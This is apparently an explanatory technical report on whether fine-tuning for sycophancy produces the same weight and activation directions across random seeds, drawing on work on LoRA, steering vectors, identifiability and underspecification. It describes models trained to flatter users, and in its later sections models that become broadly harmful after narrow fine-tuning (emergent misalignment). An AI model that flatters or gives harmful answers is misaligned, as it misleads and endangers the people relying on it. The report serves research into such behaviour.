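# Whether fine-tuning for the same behavior writes the same directions across random seeds

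## Fine-tuning, adapters, seeds and directions

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a comparatively small set of examples, usually to give it a new skill or manner. The training program shuffles the examples and often starts some new weights at random values. A number called the random seed determines both the order of the examples and those starting values. Rerunning the program with the same seed produces the same model, apart from small rounding differences between machines, while changing the seed produces a slightly different one. This report is about how much, and in what sense, those models differ.

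Suppose a team fine-tunes a chat model on a few thousand questions with sycophantic answers, meaning answers that flatter users or agree with whatever they seem to believe. The team does this twice from the same starting model, using a different random seed each time. Both copies become sycophantic and will, for example, call a mediocre poem wonderful. But nothing in the procedure guarantees that the two runs changed the model's billions of weights in the same way. If they did, someone could find a "sycophancy direction" in one copy and use it to detect or remove sycophancy in the other. Otherwise, a direction from the first copy might be useless in the second, even though the two behave alike.

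In this report, the *base model* is the trained model that all the compared copies start from, whether or not it has had chat training. Many papers use the term only for models that have not. A *trait* is the behavioral tendency that the fine-tuning aims to instill, which here is sycophancy.

### What fine-tuning changes in the weights

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer consists mostly of matrices of learned numbers, called weights. If W₀ is one of these matrices in the base model and W is the same matrix after fine-tuning, the weight update is ΔW = W − W₀. Researchers also call the update a task vector, especially when they join the updates of all the matrices into one long list. Adding the updates to the base model's weights gives exactly the fine-tuned model.

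Full fine-tuning can change every entry of every matrix. A cheaper method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes W₀ and restricts the update to a product of two thin matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues, in *LoRA*, introduced it in 2021, and the update has the form

ΔW = (α/r) BA.

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and r columns. The rank r is often between 4 and 64, and the constant α scales the update. A and B together form a LoRA adapter, which at rank 8 holds 65,536 numbers, compared with almost 17 million in the full matrix. A converts the incoming vector into r numbers, and B converts those numbers into an output that the layer adds to the output of W₀.

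Training starts with small random numbers in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the run begins exactly at the base model. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024) explain in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* why A cannot also start at zero. Each matrix's gradient has the other matrix as a factor, so if both matrices were zero, both gradients would be zero and the adapter would never learn. Starting with a random B and a zero A would also work, but Hayou and colleagues found that it performs worse on average. PEFT, a software package for this kind of fine-tuning, uses a random A and a zero B by default.

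Because B starts at zero, the first training step changes only B, by an amount that depends on the random A. The early update therefore responds only to the r input directions that the seed drew, so copy 1 and copy 2 initially respond to different directions in the same text. Training may later move the two A matrices toward common directions, but nothing forces them to align completely.

Careful comparisons use the product BA rather than the factors A and B. Doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves ΔW unchanged, so the two factors are not separately identifiable from the finished model.

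### Directions in the activations

A model's weights are fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the model computes from those weights as it processes a particular text, and they change with every word. They are easiest to examine in the residual stream, a running vector at each token position (a token is a word or piece of a word). Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, the vector has 4,096 entries.

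Adding a further vector to the stream by hand can change what the model writes. Such a vector is a steering vector, and there is a simple recipe for one. Collect responses that show the trait and responses that do not, average the residual stream over each group at some layer, and subtract:

v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it).

The result is a persona vector v for the trait. Researchers steer the model by adding c·v to the stream while it writes, with a positive number c for more of the trait and a negative one for less.

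*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) shows how much sampling goes into one of these vectors. The researchers computed directions for 275 characters, such as a jester or an oracle, in three open models. For each character, they wrote five system prompts (standing instructions that the user does not see) with another language model's help and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses. A further model judged whether each response played the part. They discarded the responses that did not and averaged the middle-layer residual stream over all the tokens of the rest. They then subtracted the mean of the characters' vectors from the mean for the model's ordinary assistant behavior. When they steered the models away from the assistant end of this difference vector, the models took on other personas more readily, which is evidence that the direction affects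 behavior rather than merely correlating with it.

Given a base model and two copies fine-tuned to be sycophantic, one can extract a persona vector from any of the three models. One can also measure the shift that fine-tuning caused by running the same text through a copy and the base model and averaging the difference in their activations. These vectors may differ from one another. Even if they match, the two copies' weight updates may differ, because many different changes to the weights can push the residual stream in the same direction.

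### What "a different seed" changes

At least seven sources of chance can separate two sycophantic copies, or two measurements made on them.

| Source of chance | What it sets | Does a new training seed change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter initialization | Starting values of A | Yes with LoRA; does not exist in full fine-tuning |
| Data order | Which examples come when, and in which batch | Usually, but it depends on the code |
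| Dropout | Which units training switches off at random at each step | Yes, unless the dropout rate is zero |
| Sampling of synthetic training data | The wording of the sycophantic answers | No, unless the team generates them anew for each run |
| Sampling for vector extraction | The prompts and responses behind a persona vector | No |
| Decoding | The tokens drawn when the finished model answers | No |
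| Pretraining seed | The base model itself | No |

People who report results over "different seeds" nearly always mean some combination of the first three rows, and often do not say which. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) found 14 papers that used the random seed as a single factor covering initialization, sample order and the model's own randomness. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare for large models because each extra run is expensive.

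Full fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and adds no random matrix, so the seed acts mainly through data order and dropout. In LoRA, the seed also sets the random initial values of the matrix A. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, set dropout to zero in their LoRA runs, so changing the seed could affect only A and perhaps data order. They attribute the differences they found to A.

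A seed can also control less than researchers intend because of how the code is written. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, reports results over three seeds, but the seed was never passed to the part of the program that shuffles the data. The three runs therefore differed in starting weights and dropout but saw the examples in the same order. The paper discloses this, but the same fault may have gone unnoticed in other studies.

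Varying only the initialization or only the data order changes test scores nearly as much as varying both. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 2,100 times on four classification tasks. They gave initialization and data order separate seeds and ran every combination. Only 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights started at random values, those in the new final layer that these tasks required, though all the weights were trained. On the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, the scores had an overall standard deviation of 0.101. It averaged 0.090 with the initialization fixed and 0.095 with the data order fixed. Pretraining shows much the same pattern. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a small model had a standard deviation of 0.0082 with both sources varied,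 0.0076 with only the initialization varied, and 0.0072 with only the data order varied.

The directions that fine-tuning writes could well depend on what the seed changes. Reshuffling the data changes the path that training takes from a common starting point, whereas redrawing the adapter's A matrix changes which input directions the adapter can respond to. A study that varies only the shuffle may therefore find far more agreement than one that redraws A, even though both would be described as using "different seeds".

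The table also lists sources of variation that the training seed doesn't control, and these can cause confusion too. If two teams each generate their own sycophantic answers, their data differ as well as their seeds, and either could explain a difference between their models. If one team extracts a persona vector twice from the same model with different prompts, the two vectors will differ somewhat even without any training. A new pretraining seed is the most drastic change because it produces a new base model. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on identical data, with only the initial weights or the data order changed, still wrote text that a classifier could tell apart.

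### Measuring whether two directions agree

The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The vectors a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3) have a dot product of 3·4 + 4·3 = 24 and a length of 5 each, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16°. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular, and −1 means opposite. The cosine doesn't depend on length, so a weak update and a strong one can have a cosine of 1. To compare weight updates, one writes each matrix out as a long vector and computes the cosine in the same way.

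Two weight updates can have a low cosine even when they write to the same output direction. The simplest update has rank one, ΔW = uvᵀ. It takes the dot product of the input with v and adds that multiple of u to the output. The cosine between two such updates is cos(u₁, u₂) × cos(v₁, v₂). If both write to the same output direction but read from perpendicular input directions, their cosine is 1 × 0 = 0.

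Principal angles deal with this by comparing whole subspaces, such as the sets of all output directions that each adapter can write to. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. For example, a floor and a ramp that rises from it at 60° share the line where they meet, so the first angle is 0° and the second is 60°. If the columns of the matrices U₁ and U₂ are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the singular values of U₁ᵀU₂ are the cosines of the principal angles. For the floor and ramp, these are 1 and 0.5.

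Papers often summarize the angles in a single number, but they don't all calculate it the same way. Hu and colleagues average the squared cosines, which for the floor and the ramp gives (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Reading*, take the square root of that average, which gives 0.79. Anyone comparing overlap scores from two papers first has to check which formula each one uses.

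Nikolich and colleagues report both cosines and angles for a small open model that they trained on mathematics problems, keeping the seed fixed and varying the training method. Training on all sampled solutions and training on only the correct ones gave updates with a cosine of 0.977. Between the two updates' ten strongest output directions in each matrix, the smallest angle was typically 6.7° but the largest was 36°. So even these nearly parallel updates differ in their weaker directions. This difference barely affects the cosine because it weights directions by their strength, while principal angles count them all equally.

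### How large a cosine chance produces

People used to correlations tend to read a cosine of 0.02 as nothing. In high dimensions that can be badly wrong.

The cosine between two random unit vectors in d dimensions has a typical size of 1/√d. If the axes are rotated so that the first vector lies along axis one, the cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. In a residual stream with 4,096 entries, the typical size is 0.016, so a cosine of 0.02 is about what chance would give. In a million dimensions, the typical size is 0.001, so the same cosine is twenty times the typical chance value.

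Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, studied image models whose updates have about 14 million entries. They give 0.000212 as the average absolute cosine between two random vectors of that size. Their adapters for the same task on differently pretrained models had an average absolute cosine of 0.00134, which is about six times higher but still makes them perpendicular for most practical purposes. Those models differed in their pretraining data, so this is not a comparison of seeds. A more careful baseline uses random updates with the same shapes and rank as the real ones, as *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) does for its rank-16 adapters.

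Pulici and colleagues provide the clearest example. They trained one rank-8 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 150 Wikipedia articles and compared all 11,175 pairs, averaging the cosine over 224 matrices. The mean was 0.0066. Random updates of the same shapes gave cosines that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.00002, and even the least similar pair of adapters was 192 of those standard deviations above zero. The adapters' output subspaces overlapped by 0.155 on the square-root measure, averaged over the matrices, compared with 0.051 expected for random subspaces. The adapters are therefore almost perpendicular but clearly related. Pulici and colleagues also estimate that two LoRA adapters that received identical training signals through independent random A matrices would still reach a cosine of only about 0.0018.

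The baseline does not show what the adapters share. The articles were all different, so it is unlikely to be the content of any one of them. Pulici and colleagues also found that an adapter trained on the wrong article gave 82% of the right adapter's benefit when the prompt included the relevant article. This suggests that all the adapters had learned to extract answers from a text, which may account for some of the overlap. Two sycophantic copies could likewise overlap because both learned the length and layout of the training answers, with flattery contributing little. A test would be to fine-tune a third copy on the same questions with honest answers in the same format, and check whether its update matches the other two as closely as they match each other.

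## What it means for a direction to be identifiable

Cosines and principal angles measure how closely the directions from two fine-tunes agree. Whether to expect agreement depends on how much the evidence determines, which statisticians call identifiability.

A parameter of a statistical model is identifiable if different values of it always produce different distributions of observations. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, write the condition as

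p_θ′ = p_θ* ⟹ θ′ = θ*,

where p_θ is the distribution that the parameters θ produce. Suppose that each observation is a + b plus some noise. The sum a + b is identifiable, but a and b are not, because a = 1 and b = 4 produce exactly the same data as a = 2 and b = 3. Collecting more data does not help.

The function a neural network computes does not uniquely determine its weights. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the list of weights but not the function. Researchers therefore settle for identifiability up to an equivalence class, a set of solutions that differ only by a stated kind of change. For example, principal component analysis finds the directions along which data vary most. If v is the first component, −v describes the data equally well, so the component is identifiable up to its sign. For a hidden layer, the class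 includes every ordering of the neurons, which means 3,628,800 orderings for ten neurons.

So it makes little sense to ask whether "the sycophancy direction" is identifiable without saying from what evidence, and up to what changes.

### One model or many runs

People often merge two questions about identifiability. The within-model question is whether a finished model's behavior determines which direction in its activations produces sycophancy. The across-run question is whether the training data determine that direction, so that fine-tuning produces the same one with every seed.

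Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many steering vectors are equivalent within a single model, meaning that adding them at the same strength gives the same outputs for every prompt. They argue that this happens because changes in much of the activation space don't affect the output of later layers. Explanations of whole networks have a similar problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every subnetwork and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own, each with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. These all came from one trained network, so they can't be attributed to differences between seeds.

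Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, call representations statistically identifiable if retraining produces the same ones, up to a simple transformation such as a rotation and perhaps a small error. Comparing runs across seeds tests for this property. Representations are structurally identifiable if they also match some real quantity behind the data. Every seed could therefore produce the same "sycophancy direction" without that direction corresponding to any single thing in the world.

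The answer to either question can be yes while the answer to the other is no. Suppose a linear network has two hidden neurons, two outputs and an invertible output matrix W₂. Adding v to the hidden layer changes the output by W₂v, and no other vector has that effect, so behavior determines v. But a second training run may produce the same function with the two neurons swapped, and the vector with the same effect there is v with its entries swapped.

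The opposite case can arise in a linear network with three hidden neurons and an output layer that gives the third neuron a weight of zero. If the output layer is frozen and the layer below it is fine-tuned using squared error plus a penalty on the size of the change, the loss has only one minimum. Every run that converges therefore finds the same update and the same activation shift, say (1, 0, 0), whatever its seed. The data determine the direction across runs, but a single model's behavior doesn't, because steering with (1, 0, 5) would produce exactly the same outputs.

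### Five senses of "the same"

Someone who says that two fine-tunes made the same change could mean any of five things:

1. The weight updates are equal, entry by entry.
2. The updates use the same subspace, either on the input side (the directions they respond to) or on the output side (the directions they write to).
3. The pattern of similarities among several traits is the same. For example, the updates for sycophancy and deference have a cosine of 0.6 under both seeds.
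4. The same text shifts the activations in the same way.
5. The models behave the same.

A very small network is enough to separate them. It is a two-layer linear network, ŷ = W₂W₁x, the kind that Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyze in full generality. Let the input x₁ measure how firmly a user states an opinion and x₂ how proud of it the user sounds. The output is a single number, the strength of the model's agreement. In the base model,

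W₁ = [1 0; 0 1] and W₂ = [1 1],

where a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix. The base model's output is thus x₁ + x₂. In the training data, firm users always sound equally proud, so every input is a multiple of (1, 1). The target for (1, 1) is 3, while the base model gives 2, and the other targets are in proportion. If fine-tuning changes only W₁, each of these updates fits the data perfectly:

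D = [1 0; 0 0], E = [0 0; 1 0], F = [0 1; 0 0].

D, E and F each have a single nonzero entry, in a different place, so the cosine between any two of them is 0. D makes the first hidden neuron respond more to x₁, E makes the second neuron respond to x₁, and F makes the first neuron respond to x₂.

| What one compares | D and E | D and F |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | Perpendicular | Perpendicular |
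| Input side | Same direction | Perpendicular |
| Output side | Perpendicular | Same direction |
| Activation shift on (1, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (1, 0) |
| Output for (1, 1), seen in training | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Output for (1, 0), not seen | 2 and 2 | 2 and 1 |

D and F can both fit only because the training data never separate firmness from pride. Adding the input (1, 0) with a target of 2 would rule out F, but no data could rule out E in favor of D, because the two give the same output for every input. Braun and colleagues describe both kinds of freedom in general. Weights attached to input directions that never occur in the data can take any value, and for any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves all outputs unchanged.

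To show how much hidden representations can vary, they arranged a linear network's representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant without changing its outputs. They also moved a nonlinear network's activations for 1,024 images of handwritten digits to form a picture of two elephants, without changing the labels it predicted on the whole training set.

Measuring the pattern of similarities between traits requires a second trait. Suppose deference should raise the output by 1.4 for each unit of x₁. Under seed 1, sycophancy shifts the hidden neurons by (1, 0) and deference shifts them by (0.6, 0.8). Under seed 2, the shifts are (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). Both seeds produce the same behavior and a cosine of 0.6 between the traits, even though their sycophancy shifts are perpendicular. A third seed could produce the same behavior with shifts of (1, 0) and (1.4, 0), which have a cosine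 of 1. So equal behavior on every trait doesn't guarantee an equal pattern of similarities.

Equal weight updates on the same base model do guarantee everything else on the list, provided that they match in length as well as direction and, for the pattern of similarities, that they match for every trait. Few other implications hold:

- Equal activation shifts lead to equal behavior on the same inputs only if the later layers also match. If a run made the change D and also changed W₂ to [1 0], its output for (1, 1) would be 2 instead of 3. Equal average shifts guarantee even less, since moving one prompt by 2 and another by 0 gives the same average as moving both by 1.
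- Equal subspaces guarantee none of the others. D and −D use the same input and output directions and have opposite effects.
- An equal pattern of similarities is compatible with opposite behavior, because reversing the sign of every trait's update leaves all the cosines between traits unchanged.

### Which solution training finds

Many solutions may exist without different seeds finding different ones. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, write the update that plain gradient descent makes to a matrix as

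ΔW = −Σₜ ηₜ gₜᵀxₜ,

where ηₜ is the learning rate at step t, xₜ is the input to the matrix, and gₜ is the gradient of the loss at its output, both written as rows. The input side of an update thus comes from activations and the output side from gradients.

In the small network, every xₜ is a multiple of (1, 1), and so is every gₜ, because W₂ weights the two neurons equally. Full fine-tuning of W₁ can therefore only produce updates that are multiples of [1 1; 1 1], which excludes D, E and F. The only such multiple that fits the data is [¼ ¼; ¼ ¼], so if training converges, it reaches that update regardless of data order.

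LoRA behaves differently because its update can depend on the seed. For example, a rank-1 adapter with its A matrix frozen at its random starting value ends training at [½ 0; ½ 0] if the seed sets A along (1, 0), and at [0 ½; 0 ½] if the seed sets A along (0, 1). These updates are perpendicular, yet they produce the same activation shift and output on the training inputs. Perpendicular draws are an extreme case in two dimensions, but in 4,096 dimensions any two random rows are nearly perpendicular. When A is trainable, as it normally is, both copies of A gain a component along (1, 1), and the updates become more alike.

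Training can also favor some solutions over others by keeping weights small. Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions with the smallest total squared weights are unique up to a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer. The training data then determine how similar the hidden representations of any two inputs are, but not the coordinates of either representation. These solutions are therefore the same in the third sense but not the first, though for inputs rather than traits. Neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs was enough to narrow the solutions in this way.

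### Why separately pretrained models need alignment

Reordering the hidden neurons of a two-layer network replaces W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ, where P is a permutation matrix, and leaves the network's function unchanged even if the neurons are nonlinear. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* that the usual random initializations treat all neurons in a layer alike, so the initial draw determines which neuron learns which feature. Neuron 12 in one pretrained model therefore has no special connection to neuron 12 in another.

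*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) describes further ways to change a transformer's weights without changing the function it computes. In the feed-forward layers, one can reorder the neurons. In the residual stream, one can apply any rotation O if the normalization layers are in a suitable form and the surrounding weights undo the rotation. Inside each attention head, invertible changes to one matrix can cancel changes to another. A steering vector v in the original model becomes Ov in the rotated one. If O is a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, v and Ov will be nearly perpendicular even though the two models compute exactly the same function.

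To compare such models, researchers first run the same inputs through both and find the rotation that best maps one set of activations onto the other, which is called orthogonal Procrustes alignment. Son and colleagues tried this on two image models with the same design but different pretraining data. The models agreed closely on which images resembled each other, but before alignment the cosine similarities between their activations were extremely low. A rotation estimated from 100 examples raised them substantially.

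A rotation doesn't remove every difference between two models' representations. Nelson and colleagues compared two small Pythia-160M language models trained independently on the same data. They measured the average mismatch between the models' representations as a fraction of the representations' overall spread. The mismatch was 0.219 after the best reordering of coordinates, 0.150 after the best rotation, and 0.131 after the best linear map. Independent component analysis, which looks for coordinates that vary independently of one another, can in theory reduce the unknown rotation to a reordering with some sign changes. For this pair, it closed only 25% of the gap between the best reordering and the best rotation.

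In a language model, the probability of the next token y after a text x depends on the dot product f(x)·g(y) between a final-layer representation of the text and a vector for the token. Multiplying every f(x) by an invertible matrix M and every g(y) by the inverse of Mᵀ leaves all the dot products unchanged. Roeder and colleagues prove that, if the possible outputs are varied enough, the final-layer representations of two models with exactly equal probabilities can differ only in this way, by a linear map. In their comparison of four sizes of GPT-2, the final layers were more linearly related than the earlier layers.

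However, the theorem requires the two models' output probabilities to be exactly equal. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) construct pairs of models whose output distributions are arbitrarily close in KL divergence but whose representations are not related by any linear map. Two sycophantic copies will never have exactly equal probabilities, so the theorem alone cannot guarantee that their activations match.

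### Why fine-tunes of one base model are comparable

Fine-tuning begins after pretraining has given each neuron its role. In the small network, swapping the two hidden neurons would bring no benefit and would require the update [−1 1; 1 −1], which has length 2. That is four times the length of the update that full fine-tuning finds, which is 0.5.

Bürgin and colleagues prove a more general result for networks whose weights are the sum of a large random part, fixed and shared by all runs, and a smaller trainable part. The extra weight needed to swap two neurons' roles grows roughly with the squared distance between their fixed parts, so training that favors small weights should give the neurons the same roles in every run. The exception is neurons whose fixed parts respond almost identically to the inputs that actually occur, which remain interchangeable. A fine-tuned matrix W₀ + ΔW has the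 same form, with the base model's weights W₀ as the fixed part, but the analogy is imperfect because Bürgin and colleagues trained their networks from scratch.

Son and colleagues provide some direct support. In their image models, the activations entering each layer stayed close to the base model's throughout fine-tuning.

Methods that add and subtract task vectors depend on these common coordinates. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) notes that they usually assume all the models started from the same weights. Moving a task vector to a separately pretrained model takes an extra step. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) first reorders the vector's entries to match the new model's neurons. The same reordering works for every fine-tune of the original model, because the mismatch is between the two base models.

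The cosine between two updates is meaningful when they share coordinates, but it can still be low. D and E start from the same base model, yet they are perpendicular because they change different neurons. So if two sycophantic copies of one model have nearly perpendicular updates, the two runs probably changed different things, and reordered neurons are unlikely to be the reason.

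## Underspecification: equal training scores, different behavior

In the small network, the updates D and F fit the training data equally well but gave different outputs for a firm user who did not sound proud. Full-sized models have the same problem. A training setup is underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. Such models may still behave differently on other inputs.

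D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue from three premises:

1. Many different models reach nearly the same held-out score.
2. The training procedure responds only to that kind of score, so arbitrary choices such as the seed help determine which of these models it returns.
3. The models behave differently on inputs unlike the training data.

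If all three hold, a good held-out score is weak evidence of how a particular model will behave in a new setting.

D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so case counts from the first weeks determine only that difference. β = 0.5 with D = 5 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give a rate of 0.3, but about 23% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 40% with the second. The fitting program has to start from some guess for D, and they show that this guess determines the forecast.

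The second premise can hold even if training consistently reaches one solution. Full fine-tuning of the small network reached the same update regardless of data order, even though many other updates also fit the data. It therefore takes experiments to tell whether a real training setup is underspecified in a way that matters. D'Amour and colleagues tested for this by retraining models with small changes, such as a new seed. On shifted inputs, they looked for large differences between the models that the held-out score did not predict and that were too systematic to be noise.

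In one case, they fine-tuned a large pretrained image model 30 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. The runs differed in their seed and in the distribution used to initialize the new weights. Held-out accuracy averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points. On the same photographs with heavily altered contrast, accuracy averaged 46.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, about twenty times as large. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation was 0.5 points, but two runs gave different labels to 25% of the photographs on average, compared with 9% for ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of objects.

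They also analyzed a network whose first layer stays frozen at random values while the second layer learns, much like a LoRA adapter with a frozen A. Two such networks with different first layers have nearly the same error on held-out data. Yet a small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one network, can triple its error and leave the other almost unaffected, because the random first layer determines which input directions each network is sensitive to.

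### One hundred fine-tunes of BERT

In the best-known demonstration for language models, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run used the same pretrained weights and the same data, a collection of sentence pairs called MNLI. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the new final layer.

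They then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes a shortcut. In MNLI, a sentence that reuses the words of another usually follows from it, so a model can do well by checking for shared words. In some HANS pairs, the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it.

| Test | Example of a pair | Lowest accuracy | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
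| Held-out MNLI | – | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | "The doctor visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| HANS, prepositional phrase | "The tourist by the manager saw the artists" / "The artists saw the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| HANS, passive | "The student was stopped by the doctor" / "The student stopped the doctor" | 0% | 4% | 1% |

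On MNLI, pairs of these models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. On the swapped sentences, however, some runs always used the shortcut, while others avoided it two times out of three. Every run failed on the passives, so that failure did not depend on the seed.

According to McCoy and colleagues, the variation arises because the training loss has many minima that are equally good for MNLI, and small chance differences in training determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that found that models that use the shortcut and models that don't lie in separate basins of the loss.

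### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

All 100 models started from the same pretrained BERT, and McCoy and colleagues guessed that repeating the pretraining would make the results vary even more. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) made this testable in *The MultiBERTs* by pretraining BERT 25 times with different seeds. They fine-tuned each model five times and counted how often pairs of fine-tuned models gave the same answer.

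Two models that shared a pretraining seed but had different fine-tuning seeds disagreed on 6.4% of MNLI examples, compared with 9.9% when their pretraining seeds also differed. On the HANS pairs where the shortcut fails, the figures were 11.7% and 18.1%. In both tests, changing only the fine-tuning seed produced about 65% as much disagreement as changing both seeds.

D'Amour and colleagues ran a similar experiment on something closer to a trait. They pretrained a larger BERT five times, fine-tuned each model 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are, and measured whether the ratings linked occupations to men or women. The correlation between a model's associations and employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The models' accuracy barely varied and hardly predicted which ones had learned the stereotypes. The pretraining and fine-tuning seeds both contributed to the spread in correlations.

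### Seed variation in larger language models

BERT is now mainly of historical interest. It is small by current standards, and in these experiments it produced a label or a score instead of text. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Bui, Savova and Wang (2025) compared RoBERTa-large, a close relative of BERT, with Llama-3.2-3B, which is about nine times larger. They fine-tuned each model with ten seeds on 12 classification tasks, using full fine-tuning for RoBERTa and LoRA for Llama.

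Llama's accuracy varied less between seeds than RoBERTa's on ten of the 12 tasks. Bui and colleagues saw no such trend in how often two runs agreed on individual examples, although their figures show Llama's runs agreeing more often than RoBERTa's on eight tasks. The two measures differed most clearly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Llama's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, compared with 7.4 for RoBERTa, but its runs agreed on only 81% of the questions, compared with 87% for RoBERTa's. Similar accuracy across seeds is therefore poor evidence that the runs have learned the same thing. The two models differ in size, design and fine-tuning method, so the experiment cannot show which of these made Llama's accuracy vary less. It also tested the models only on held-out data, where underspecified models should look most alike.

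*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a small experiment on harmful behavior, with five fine-tunes for each combination of model and dataset that differed only in their seed. Fine-tuning always made the model substantially more harmful than its base model, but the size of the increase varied between seeds. It varied most for a Llama model with about a billion weights, whose harmfulness score after fine-tuning ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

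### Emergent misalignment across runs

Emergent misalignment should be a good place to look for underspecification. It occurs when a model trained on a narrow kind of harmful text, such as risky financial advice, begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The training examples do not determine how the model should answer those questions, so different runs might answer them differently.

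Few studies repeat such a run with a new seed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for emergent misalignment, uses one seed per configuration and warns that its error bars leave out seed variation. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. With only one model per dataset, the higher rate for finance could come from the data or from chance. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work suggested and may partly reflect quirks of the datasets. It also reports that changes in the cosine similarities between LoRA weights during training did not reliably coincide with changes in behavior.

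In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) made the most direct search for alternative solutions by varying the learning schedule, which sets the size of each training step. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model with 32 billion weights, on risky financial advice. Some schedules reduced the step size smoothly, some restarted it partway, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. If training could end in a less misaligned solution, one of these schedules might reach it.

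Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score, and recorded the largest gap in score on a scale of 0 to 100. The gap shrank as they added questions. It was 16 to 17 points with 24 test questions, about 4 points with 200 general questions, and about 2 points with 320 questions on harmful subjects. On the 320 questions, alignment score and training loss had a correlation of 0.84, so the runs that learned the financial advice best were generally the most misaligned. They found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss.

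This is evidence against underspecification, at least in the average level of misalignment for one model and one dataset. It bears only indirectly on seeds, because a new schedule changes the path of training but does not redraw the adapter's A matrix. Runs with the same average over 320 questions could also give harmful answers to different questions, just as runs with similar averages on BoolQ disagreed on individual answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that their runs may have reached the same minimum or different minima that are equally misaligned. In the second case, the behavior would match even though the weight updates differed.

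### How far the base model narrows the choice

One might object that the BERT results reflect a weak base model. If a model has already learned grammar or flattery well in pretraining, fine-tuning only has to bring it out, and the seed makes little difference.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token predictions of language models pretrained with different seeds. The predictions diverged sharply at one stage of training, and only those of the larger models later converged again. If separately pretrained models become more alike with size, several fine-tunes of one large model should be even more likely to stay alike, because they start from the same weights. However, the study compared average predictions, and most tokens in ordinary text are unrelated to any particular trait, so models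 could match closely on average and still differ in that trait.

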